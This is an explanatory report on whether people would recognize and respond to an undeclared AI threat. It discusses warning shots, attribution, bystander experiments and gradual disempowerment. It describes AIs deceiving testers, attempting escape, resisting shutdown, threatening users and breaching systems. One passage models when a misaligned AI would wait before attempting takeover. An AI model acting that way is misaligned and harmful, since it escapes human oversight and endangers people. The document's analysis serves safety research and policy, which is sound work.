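# Would humanity recognize and mobilize against an AI threat if no conflict were declared?

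## What it takes to respond to an undeclared threat

Writers on AI risk sometimes compare a conflict between people and a more capable AI to a chess game against a computer. The comparison is about who would win, and it leaves open whether people would know a conflict was under way and whether enough of them would then act together to change the outcome. An AI that turned on people, or escaped their control by accident, would not need to announce it. The first signs could be ambiguous, experts could disagree about who or what was responsible, and the harm could be spread so thinly across so many people that nobody saw its full extent.

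Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they use chess to explain what can be predicted about such an AI. Someone playing the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves, because that would take playing at least as well as Stockfish does, but can easily predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares think that as AIs that steer events in the world get smarter, their steps likewise become harder to predict while the outcome becomes easier to predict.

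The argument assumes that both chess players know they are playing. They both see every move, they take turns, and the loser finds out about the loss. A player who doesn't know a game is on won't move any pieces, and even a beginner can checkmate such an opponent in four moves. The gap in skill, on which the whole argument rests, then hardly matters.

Ignorance of a threat would also hurt people more than it hurts a chess player, because people have options that no chess player has. They can cut the power to a data center, refuse a machine access to money and networks, or decline to build the next one. Most of these options are easiest to use early on, and they help only people who know they need them.

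An undated University of Sussex page on robot takeover, *A metaphor*, says the chess picture is "simple, and it is wrong", because there would be no clear "them and us" and no single, conclusive result. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, keeps the two sides but replaces the game with a model in which wars start when bargaining fails. Goldstein expects such failures to be especially likely between people and AIs, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. But even failed bargaining requires two parties who know of each other, and in an undeclared conflict one side may not know about the other.

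### Declared conflicts, misaligned AI and loss of control

A *declared conflict* is one whose existence and parties the public knows, whether or not any government has formally declared war. The Congressional Research Service (2006), which advises the US Congress, explains that the laws of war likewise apply whenever there is armed conflict, even without a declaration.

A *misaligned AI* pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. *Loss of control* means that an AI acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. Either can occur without the other, since a misaligned AI may be weak enough to switch off, and people may lose control of an AI that has no unintended aims but malfunctions.

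Specialists do not agree on where loss of control over AI begins. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that even the two with the broadest backing differ. The International AI Safety Report describes a state with no clear path back to control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves room for recovery. Definitions from other industries did not help. In car safety, for example, the phrase can mean a vehicle veering off its driver's intended path. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can contain at high cost, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, as with human extinction.

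A *warning sign* is any observation that is evidence of a coming threat, however weak or ambiguous. A *warning shot* is an incident, short of irreversible catastrophe, that could convince people that AI is dangerous. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, limits the second term to public displays of misalignment, which would exclude a blackout caused by a criminal using an obedient AI. This report uses the wider sense because it asks what might move people to act, and such a blackout could still frighten the public.

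### Noticing, attributing, agreeing, acting

Responding to an undeclared threat takes four steps. Somebody has to notice a sign of the threat and trace it to AI. Enough people then have to agree that the threat is serious, and they have to act together while acting can still help.

Intelligence agencies have a routine method for noticing threats, which *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts to AI. The method separates an indicator, a behavior that would signal trouble if it occurred, from an indication, which is documented evidence that it has occurred. The paper lists seven indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown and the unauthorized acquisition of resources, and reports that all seven have already appeared in experiments, academic research or deployed products. Its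 warning scale runs from level 0, where nothing has been observed, to level 5, where corrective measures no longer work. Even with these signs, an undeclared threat is hard to recognize because there is no open attack after which everyone would reinterpret earlier oddities as preparation, so each oddity can still be explained innocently on its own.

*Diffuse harm* is the hardest to notice because it is spread across so many people, places or years that no single event reveals it. The extreme case is *gradual disempowerment*, in which humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any attack, as AI replaces their participation.

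*Attribution* means establishing who or what caused an event: a state, a criminal, an accident or an AI acting on its own. Each calls for a different response. A declaration of conflict identifies the enemy, but without one, attribution can take time even when an attack has plainly occurred. On September 12, 2001, the day after the attacks on the United States, NATO's *Statement by the North Atlantic Council* (2001) said that the allies' duty of collective defense would apply if the attack proved to have come from abroad. The allies confirmed that it did on October 2, almost three weeks later, after a US official had briefed them on the investigation and, in the words of NATO (2001), it had been "clearly determined" that the attackers belonged to al-Qaida. With AI, the cause can be even harder to establish. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the AI platform Hugging Face blamed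 a break-in on an autonomous AI agent but could not name the model behind it. Five days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI said that its own models were responsible.

A political response may require only a belief about the cause, not proof. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists eight conditions that a warning must meet to bring about effective action. One is attribution, which means that people must perceive AI as the cause. The post treats AI's actual responsibility as not critical. This makes the condition easier to meet, but also makes it easier for people to blame AI mistakenly.

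The third step is *recognition*, when enough people with power to act believe that a serious threat exists. A declared conflict gives people a shared story about who did what to whom. A shock can also help through what political scientists call a *focusing event*, a sudden, visible harm that moves a neglected problem onto the political agenda, and the *rally effect*, the short-lived rise in support for leaders that often follows a national crisis. Loss of control does not yet have a shared story of this kind. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe two tabletop exercises, role-played crises with elements of a loss-of-control incident, which their institute ran to test whether policymakers understood the risk. The exercises showed a gap in knowledge and perception. Stix and colleagues argue that vague definitions make this worse, because people may raise false alarms over minor failures and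 then miss the early signs of a grave one.

The last requirement is *mobilization*, the commitment of people, money and legal powers to a response on a larger scale than ordinary policy allows. In the United States, a declaration of war automatically gives the president special powers, including powers over the military, foreign trade, transportation, communications and manufacturing. A later edition of the same study, the Congressional Research Service's *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force*, notes that a declared national emergency, or simply the existence of a state of war, can also trigger most of these powers. The lack of a declaration can still cause legal problems, because courts have sometimes read "war" in a statute to mean formally declared war, and in two cases Congress had to amend the law. The larger obstacle is that someone has to decide that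 there is an emergency, which depends on recognizing the threat.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that a serious warning occurs. The chance that somebody with influence notices it is 0.8. If they do, the chance that investigators trace it to AI is 0.6. Given that, the chance that enough powerful people agree it is serious is 0.5, and if they agree, the chance that they act together in time is 0.6. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The chance that the warning gets through all four steps is

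0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.144,

or about one in seven, although no single step is worse than a coin toss. In a declared conflict the first three steps would be close to certain and only the last would remain, so the chance would be about 0.6. On these numbers the lack of a declaration costs people roughly three quarters of their chance of responding.

There may be more than one warning, which gives some reason to hope that one will eventually alert people. If there are five independent warnings, the chance that all five fail is 0.856⁵, or about 0.46, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.54.

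The assumption that warnings are independent is a poor one, though, because one warning can affect how people respond to the next. In *The Lemoine Effect*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, others rightly dismiss it, and the subject is then hard to raise again even after the technology has advanced enough to justify the worry. They name the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's language models was sentient. An earlier warning can also make a later response more likely. Their *Will there be warning shots?* suggests that if a disaster caused by a fairly weak AI did lead people to halt the race to superintelligence, it would probably be because they had already started to worry. An earlier warning might have started that worry even if it led to no action at the time.

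Warnings can also depend on each other in a third way, without any change in anyone's attitude. The same governments and companies handle every warning, so a weakness that makes the first response fail is likely to make the rest fail too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that institutions can respond at all. If they can, each warning has a 0.288 chance of succeeding, and otherwise it has none. A single warning still has a 0.144 chance, but five failures in a row are much more likely than if the warnings were independent.

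| Assumption (all figures invented) | Chance that the fifth warning succeeds after four failures | Chance that at least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings are independent | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Each failure divides the next chance by 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Each failure multiplies the next chance by 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Institutions may be unable to respond at all | 0.06 | 0.41 |

Waiting for more warnings helps a great deal in the third row but barely helps in the second, where even an endless series of them would not raise the total above 0.37. Both rows start from the same first warning, so the effect of one failure on the next matters about as much as the strength of any single step.

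### Three views and where they part

On the pessimistic reading of those numbers, people would miss the warnings or explain them away. Yudkowsky and Soares lean toward this view. So does the campaigner Holly Elmore, who treats the hope that smaller disasters will win people over as a fantasy in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025). Another worry is that people would gradually hand over their influence to AIs for ordinary reasons, so there would be no attacker to see. On the optimistic view, people would recognize the threat and act, because AIs will fail often and publicly before any of them can do irreversible damage, and a common danger tends to unite people.

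The first disagreement among these views is about whether the signs are easy to read. Optimists expect failures that a layperson can understand. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives them some support, arguing that the old assumption of a jump from "seems fine" to "we lose" looks weaker given how AI has developed. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that AIs have already deceived their testers and tried to escape in laboratory settings, and that the world was mostly indifferent. Those who expect no attacker would say that both camps are wrong to watch for an incident, because the evidence would lie in slow trends.

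Optimists see attribution as a technical problem that logs and investigators can solve, while pessimists doubt that the answer would come quickly or that the companies involved would welcome it. If there is no attacker, even a perfect investigation would find many managers and officials who each made a reasonable decision.

Whether people would unite against a threat they recognized is a separate dispute. The LessWrong post on warning shots includes backlash among its conditions, meaning that the event turns people against further AI development. But a frightening cyberattack could as easily persuade them that they need more AI for defense, and a rival's new weapon could persuade them to build a better one. In both cases people would see a danger and mobilize, but their response would speed up AI development.

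The remaining disagreement is about time. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually, which would leave room for several rounds of warning and correction. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a superintelligence would give no warning shots, so any useful warning has to come from a much weaker system, which people can easily dismiss as not the one to fear. Gradual emergence would also have a drawback, because people would have time to get used to each incident before the next one arrived.

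## The case that warnings would be missed or explained away

Around 2010, some people who thought about AI risk expected the world to take notice if anyone caught an AI lying to its creators or trying to escape. Both have since happened, with little public reaction. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is partly because the signs all came in their least worrying form. An AI tried to escape, but only in a small fraction of trials, in a contrived laboratory scenario, and maybe it was just playing a role. Any of these excuses may be true. AI developers also have an incentive to play down bad news, even to themselves, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect experts never to agree on what any single observation means.

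Disputes over a warning are also hard to settle by finding out what went wrong. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line, because they understood every part of the spacecraft. When an AI misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behavior becomes rare, but they can't explain the cause in similar detail. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to alchemists who watched colleagues go mad and didn't know that mercury was poisoning them.

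They also doubt that danger grows in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. An AI may show no plainly alarming behavior while it is still too weak to do great harm.

### Failures that look amateurish

In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened to kill users or report them to the police. It could do neither, and people turned its outbursts into songs and memes. In the 2024 essay *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, Gwern Branwen treats this as the usual response to an early warning. An AI that tries to deceive or threaten people and fails will look "amateurish, incompetent, and perhaps even adorable", like a small child who coldly announces a plan to kill you. Adults can laugh at the child because nearly all children grow out of it, an assurance nobody has about AI.

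Gwern argues more generally that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". When soldiers at a checkpoint fire at a car and kill the driver, nobody calls it a warning shot. The term applies only if nothing bad happened, and skeptics will cite that lack of harm as evidence against the danger. When people list the near misses of the Cold War, for example, skeptics reply that no city has suffered a nuclear attack since 1945, so the danger can't have been so great.

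The claim that warnings would be missed or explained away follows partly from how "warning shot" is defined. If an event that kills people doesn't count, then every warning shot is harmless and someone can always dismiss it. The argument is much weaker once the term includes incidents that do real damage, since nobody would treat a few hundred deaths as harmless. It is still a strong argument about near misses, the only warnings that do no harm.

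### Getting used to it

Organizations can get used to such warnings, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the *normalization of deviance*. Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and the design did not allow for such damage. Because those flights returned safely, engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In Vaughan's account, they were mostly following their own rules, but what counted as normal under those rules had shifted. Gwern applies the same idea to plane crashes and industrial explosions and puts more weight on motive. On this view, investigators find so many ignored warnings because nothing bad followed at the time, and people who had reasons to carry on took that as evidence of safety.

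A record without disasters is some evidence of safety, but often less than people think. Suppose you consider a practice equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 5% risk of disaster each time (the numbers are invented). After 20 uses without a disaster, the probability that it is dangerous should fall from 50% to 0.95²⁰ / (1 + 0.95²⁰), or about 26%. That is reassuring, but not enough to treat the practice as safe. A clean record is even less reassuring for AI, because a system too weak to hurt anyone will hurt nobody whether or not it is misaligned. Its record is therefore almost no evidence of what a stronger system with the same flaw would do.

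Warnings could also be missed because of the Lemoine effect, in which an alarm raised too early, and correctly dismissed, makes later ones harder to raise. Yudkowsky and Soares, who name the effect on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, use machine consciousness as their example. For decades, science fiction treated a machine's claim to have feelings and deserve rights as a bright red line. Real chatbots crossed it early, but only because their developers had trained them to imitate people. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that those systems were not conscious. It bothers them that the companies responded by instructing models not to claim consciousness, and that everyone got used to ignoring the claim. Before society reaches a bright red line, they write, it crosses a dull reddish-brown one, and then others that are each a little redder. They expect people to get used to AI escape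 attempts in the same way, so that a slightly more competent attempt tomorrow won't be news.

This account of habituation is plausible, but consciousness is a favorable example for it because nobody knows how to check whether a machine has feelings. A well-founded claim that one does would therefore look much like a bad one. It would be easier to tell an AI that drained a bank account from one that only talked about doing so.

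### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the classic study of a missed warning, found that American officials before December 1941 had plenty of evidence that Japan was preparing for war, and were even reading its diplomatic code. But the *signals*, the evidence that pointed to the coming attack, became obvious only afterward. Before the attack, they were mixed in with a great deal of *noise*, evidence that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere. Some of the noise suggested an attack in Southeast Asia or on the Soviet Union, and the army in Hawaii was guarding against sabotage.

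Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* describes the same illusion in the history of technology. In hindsight, people can pick out the events that showed powered flight or nuclear energy was close. Newspapers from the time show that contemporaries missed those signs or were very unsure about them. Excited futurists and sober scientists had been saying much the same things for decades, so a forecaster who happened to be right would have been hard to notice.

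The attack on Pearl Harbor ended the confusion that preceded it, but in an undeclared conflict a disaster can add to the confusion. Holly Elmore's essay on warning shots describes a hypothetical AI that runs the machines in intensive care units. It calculates that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients were dead, and it kills several thousand of them. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power outage, another blames a bad firmware update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has moved on, some people don't believe the finding, and others start a debate about end-of-life care. Elmore expects confusion, misattribution or normalization to be the default outcome of any such event.

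The story is invented, and it may underrate investigators. Somebody would probably look into several thousand deaths in hospitals that share one piece of software. Elmore's account of what makes a warning work is more useful. The event has to supply something that people already knew would confirm that AI is dangerous, they have to recognize it quickly, and it has to suggest what to do next. For Elmore, seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation met these conditions. It led Elmore to quit a job in another field and, months later, to found the campaign group PauseAI US. But Elmore had already spent years thinking about what it would mean if a machine could talk like that, and attributes most of the warning's effect to that preparation.

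An unprepared public could correctly blame AI for a disaster and still want more of it as protection. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if a terrorist tricked an AI into helping make a devastating bioweapon, AI companies could say that the AI was too dumb to notice and that the remedy is a smarter one. But they also think politicians could use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, provided that people in several governments had prepared for it. Similarly, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse.

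### Why a clear alarm may be rare

Pessimists also argue that people may never get a clear warning in time. An AI that is too weak to hurt many people causes only minor incidents when it misbehaves. An AI strong enough to overpower humanity has reason to stay quiet until it is nearly certain to succeed, and once it acts, it is too late for people to learn from what happened. A warning that is both clear and survivable would have to come from an AI that could do frightening damage but could not overpower humanity. If such an AI understood its position, it would have a reason to wait until it was stronger. The incidents people see would then come mostly from weak or clumsy systems, and would make AI look less dangerous than it is.

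The reason for waiting can be written as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the AI's chance of success if it acts now, *P* its chance if it waits for a better moment, and *q* the chance that it will still be running, with its aims unchanged, when that moment comes. If it cares only about succeeding, it should act now only if

*p* > *q* × *P*.

If *p* is 0.01 and *P* is 0.5 (again invented numbers), waiting is better unless *q* is below 0.02. But developers often retrain and replace their models, so *q* could be very low for any one model. An AI with little to gain from patience might act now, despite having only a 1% chance of success, and fail visibly. It would have less reason to hurry if it expected its successors to share its aims.

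The range between AIs too weak to cause alarm and AIs able to take over the world looks narrow only if the alarm has to be a failed takeover attempt. Plenty of humans could kill a crowd, though none could conquer the planet alone. Similarly, an AI employee could embezzle money, an assistant could blackmail its user, and a military AI could refuse orders at a critical moment, all without being close to able to take over. AIs would also have different flaws and aims, so they need not all follow the same patient plan. Some might be confused enough to wreck the data center they were running in.

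This makes it quite likely that some alarming incidents would come first. The pessimists' best answer is that developers fix the failures they can see, so as they train away the embezzlement and the threats, any that remain will tend to be the ones that don't show. A fall in the number of incidents could then mean that AIs had become safer or that the dangerous ones had become more careful. The earlier incidents would still be a warning, but only to people willing to generalize from an AI that stole money to one that might seize power. It also matters how many people have to be willing, because an incident that prompts engineers and regulators to act is much easier to imagine than one that convinces most skeptics.

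### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay is about the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can, rather than about an attack. But it offers a reason why people might not act even when they have all seen the same warning sign.

The reason comes from a psychology experiment that Latané and Darley published in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room, then piped in smoke through a vent. Some students were alone, some sat in groups of three who all didn't know the plan, and some sat with two actors told to show no concern. *Bystander Apathy*, an earlier post by Yudkowsky, gives the results.

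| Who was in the room | How often anyone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student | 75% |
| Three students | 38% |
| One student and two passive actors | 10% |

The middle figure, 38%, is worse than it looks, because any of the three students could have reported the smoke. If each had behaved as they would alone, at least one would have reported it 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). For the rate to drop to 38%, each student's own chance of reporting would have to fall to about 15%, assuming they decided independently. But there were only eight such groups, and somebody reported the smoke in three of them, so 38% is only a rough estimate.

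*Bystander Apathy* gives the two standard explanations for why bystanders fail to act. Under *diffusion of responsibility*, everyone hopes somebody else will take on the burden of acting. Under *pluralistic ignorance*, people try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, and see only others doing the same. Yudkowsky relies on the second. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, yet people who hesitate over smoke will walk out when the alarm rings. Yudkowsky argues that the alarm creates *common knowledge*. Everyone knows about the possible fire and knows that everyone else knows, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

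Yudkowsky argues that no sign of approaching AGI will ever serve as a clear alarm, because every sign will remain open to dispute. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned more about how well a computer could play chess without general intelligence than about how close AGI was. This will tend to happen with each new milestone, since the first impressive tasks that machines master are likely to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

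Yudkowsky argues that experts can't provide the warning either, because they judge how far off an invention is by how hard the work feels to them at the moment. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later the Wrights flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had mostly agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers.

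Yudkowsky also cites a 2017 survey in which machine learning researchers gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be automated within 121 years. Other researchers, asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, gave the same chance within 44 years. The gap may be partly due to the questionnaire, since the researchers who gave the later date had first estimated dates for several particular occupations. Yudkowsky picked the stories about Wright and Fermi because the experts were wrong, and he concedes that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. The stories show that confident experts can fail to see that a technology is close, but not how often this happens.

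The argument implies that people must choose to act without an alarm. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, quotes his essay's prediction that those who don't will act too late to help much in the best case, and in the average case will do nothing "until after it's essentially over".

### Do fire alarms work like that?

Katja Grace (2021), one of the researchers who ran the survey, replied to Yudkowsky's essay in *Beyond fire alarms*. Grace agrees with about half of it, but not with its account of fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with passive actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing as well. When a Woolworths store in Manchester burned in 1979, ten people died, all in the restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals despite the smoke and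 the alarm. Grace thinks real alarms work mostly by waking people up, by making an unbearable noise, or because some authority will be angry with anyone who stays.

On this account, concern builds or fades gradually as people respond to one another, without a single moment that frees everyone to act at once. One person asks whether anybody else can smell smoke, another sniffs and frowns, and somebody goes to look. Fear of embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. Grace's examples include the ozone layer, where a small number of worried people investigated before a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences led to national bans on the chemicals responsible. Worry about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, likewise spread from a few scientists and led to the Asilomar conference on the risks, though other scientists opposed the worried ones to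 the end.

Grace also doubts that embarrassment explains the results of the smoke-filled room experiment. In a companion experiment, *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), people overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Those who believed others were also listening were slower to report it, even though the others could not see them. The students who did not report the smoke said afterwards that they had not thought it was a fire. They took it for steam, air-conditioning vapor or, in two cases, a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They may have been hiding their fear, perhaps even from themselves. It is just as possible that being around calm people changed what they thought they were seeing. That would be more worrying for AI, because people who sincerely see no danger have no hidden concern that an alarm could free them to act on.

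Later research supports a modest version of the bystander effect. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 effect sizes from studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker when the bystanders were real participants instead of passive actors. It was also weaker in emergencies that people perceived as dangerous, which Fischer and colleagues think people recognize faster and more clearly. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video footage of real public conflicts in three places. At least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, and more often when more people were around.

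Violence in the street is easy to recognize, however, and one person may be enough to stop it. An ambiguous sign from an AI is more like the smoke, and many powerful people would have to agree on a response. Grace's reassuring examples, the ozone layer and recombinant DNA, also didn't involve a threat that might hide as it grew. And they are dangers that people noticed, while dangers that people talked themselves out of noticing leave fewer examples.

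Yudkowsky's claim that there will be no agreed alarm for AI looks sound, but it doesn't follow that people will never act. Some people are already warning about AI, and the important question now is whether others will join them. Grace thinks that each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next, while the Lemoine effect implies that those who speak too early make it harder. Grace's view has the better historical examples. The Lemoine effect seems most likely where early alarms turn out to be plainly wrong.

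Even so, Grace admits that the gradual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge", and suspects that people will act together too late on AI. One of Grace's remedies is to build a fire alarm for AI. Well before any fire, when nobody fears looking silly, people build fire alarms and decide what everyone must do when they ring. For AI, that would mean choosing measurable thresholds in advance and getting the relevant authorities to agree on which precautions to take if a system crosses them. Investigators could still argue about whether a system had crossed a threshold, but they would not first have to argue about whether it was acceptable to worry.

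## The case that there would be no attacker to see

A threshold agreed in advance helps only if an AI system crosses it. Some researchers think gradual disempowerment could happen without any system crossing one. Companies, governments and individuals would hand over one task after another because AI did each better or more cheaply.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest statement of this view. It argues that economies, cultures and states have mostly served people because they could not function without them. This need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers may matter even more than people's deliberate efforts to steer these systems, such as voting or boycotting a company. The paper argues that the need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

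*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back, so depending on AI is not enough by itself.

### What happens when institutions stop needing people

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labor, a share that has hardly changed in a century. So the economy consists mainly of people making things for other people. You can buy a coffee because thousands of strangers found it worthwhile to grow, ship and brew it, and because somebody pays you for your work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. If AI can do nearly all mental work, there may be nothing to move on to. People would then lose their wages, and with them the spending that gives companies a reason to make what people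 want.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A company that has a person check every decision would lose business to one that doesn't. Employers must follow many rules about human workers and pay taxes on their wages, but few such rules cover AI. And once people expect AI to take over a skill, they have less reason to learn it, so AI takes it over sooner.

The early signs could look like good news. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before AI has taken over the last task. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a stage of *relative* disempowerment, in which people are richer than ever but make a shrinking share of the decisions. Anyone looking for a threat then would see economic growth and cheap goods. In *absolute* disempowerment, which might follow, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw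 materials, and people struggle to afford necessities.

The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear, which limited how harmful a lasting belief could be. AI systems can now write and recommend things too, so an idea might spread because it suits AIs, whatever it does to people. A small example is Sydney, the Bing persona that threatened users in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behavior in another company's model. Kulveit and colleagues say the harm from this has been small.

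States have needed people to pay taxes, fight and staff government offices, which gave even selfish rulers a reason to educate their subjects and grant them rights. Governments funded by oil need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect. A dictator also needs police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. Automated surveillance and weapons could remove that check, and might let a government stop a protest before it began.

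The three systems can correct one another, since governments regulate companies and voters replace governments, but companies also influence governments and voters. The tobacco industry, for example, spent its profits on shaping policy and public attitudes. Fixing one system can also weaken another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People can still buy things, but they now depend on the government's payments, and the government no longer depends on their taxes. If the government also regulates AI-made news and entertainment to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they believe. A country that refuses all this risks falling behind its rivals.

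This is the least developed part of the argument. The same links could help people, because all three systems start out serving them at least fairly well, and Kulveit and colleagues don't show that the harmful effects would outweigh the helpful ones. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, questions that starting point, arguing that the theory depends on how well institutions serve people today and that its measure of this may be wrong. If institutions already serve people badly, the drift would be harder to see, because it would look like ordinary politics.

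### Earlier versions of the idea

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning would make it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure. Police could reduce reported crime without reducing crime, and investors could grow rich on paper while losing control over what their companies did. People would fix such problems for a while, until the system became too complicated for them to understand. Christiano thinks there might never be a moment when most people agreed that society had gone wrong. Many would vaguely sense a problem, and some would demand reform without knowing what to reform. He adds that promptly fixing every small failure could leave people with no medium-sized failures to learn from.

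Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells the story of a "production web". Companies adopt software that does the work of managers, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and other industries begin to trade mostly with each other, and their last human workers leave with generous retirement packages. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that the companies are harming consumers. People eventually become certain that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, but by then they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. Critch tells two other versions with the same ending, one in which engineers lose their jobs before managers and one in which banks automate instead of being left behind.

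The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this kind of danger *accumulative* risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes it as smaller harms, usually classified as ethical or social problems, that build up until they pass a critical threshold. The paper contrasts this with *decisive* risk, a single overwhelming event. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a collapse that everyone would notice, but gradual disempowerment could happen without one, so it is harder to recognize.

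### A ministry over seven years

A hypothetical ministry decides who receives disability benefits. It has a long backlog and a tight budget, and each year it gives AI one more task.

| Year | What the ministry hands over | Why it makes sense at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarizing medical files | The average wait falls from nine months to four |
| 2 | Recommending a decision | An audit finds that when the AI and a caseworker disagree, the AI is usually right |
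| 3 | Approving clear cases | Claimants get their money the next day, and nobody appeals an approval |
| 4 | Refusing weak cases, with a caseworker's signature | Similar claimants now get similar answers |
| 5 | Reading appeals | Claimants use AI to write them, and there are too many for people to read |
| 6 | Drafting changes to the eligibility rules | The AI has read every file, and no official has |
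| 7 | Estimating what a change in the rules would cost | The staff who used to do this have retired |

A careful official could defend every row. The fourth row might worry a journalist, but the ministry could truthfully answer that a person signs every refusal, even though each caseworker by then signs hundreds a day.

People's sense of what is normal also changes. In the first year, a caseworker who reads only the summary feels a little negligent. By the fourth, new recruits have never read a full file, and a colleague who insists on reading one seems slow. In the seventh year, an official who compares the ministry with how it was a year earlier sees one modest change.

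This *shifting baseline* can keep even a formal alarm from going off. Suppose auditors track the share of claims in which a person's judgment affects the outcome, and raise an alarm if that share falls by 20% or more in a year. If it falls by 18% every year, the alarm never goes off, although after seven years the share is down to about 25% of its starting level. If the auditors had compared each year with the year before the first handover, the alarm would have gone off in the second year, when the share was down to 67% of that level.

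To use a fixed baseline, someone has to measure the starting point before it is gone. Kulveit and colleagues say the drift is hard to measure, partly because there is no outside reference point. They suggest tracking indicators such as AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labor and capital), the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and the complexity of new laws.

In the eighth year, a new minister wants to make the rules more generous and has full legal authority to do so. But the only cost estimate comes from the AI, and nobody in the ministry can check it. The minister hasn't permanently lost control, because the ministry could suspend the system and train new caseworkers, though this would create a terrible backlog. That would become unrealistic if the auditors, the courts and the claimants' advisers had all handed over their work in similar ways, because nobody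 would be left to do the training.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave another reason why reversal could become impossible. Once people have delegated their work to billions of AIs, almost everyone doing anything in the world, including the AIs, will oppose going back.

There is little direct evidence about how often real institutions behave like the imaginary ministry. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that most studies measure people's intentions or self-reported use of AI, and few observe whether people rely on it for decisions that matter. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) argues that people ask AI for help with ever smaller tasks, and that the threshold fell from essays to two-sentence emails in 30 months. But it also cites usage data in which the average request grew about fourfold in a year, mainly because of complex programming tasks. People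 seem to be handing over larger jobs as well as smaller ones.

### Owners, losers and honest advisers

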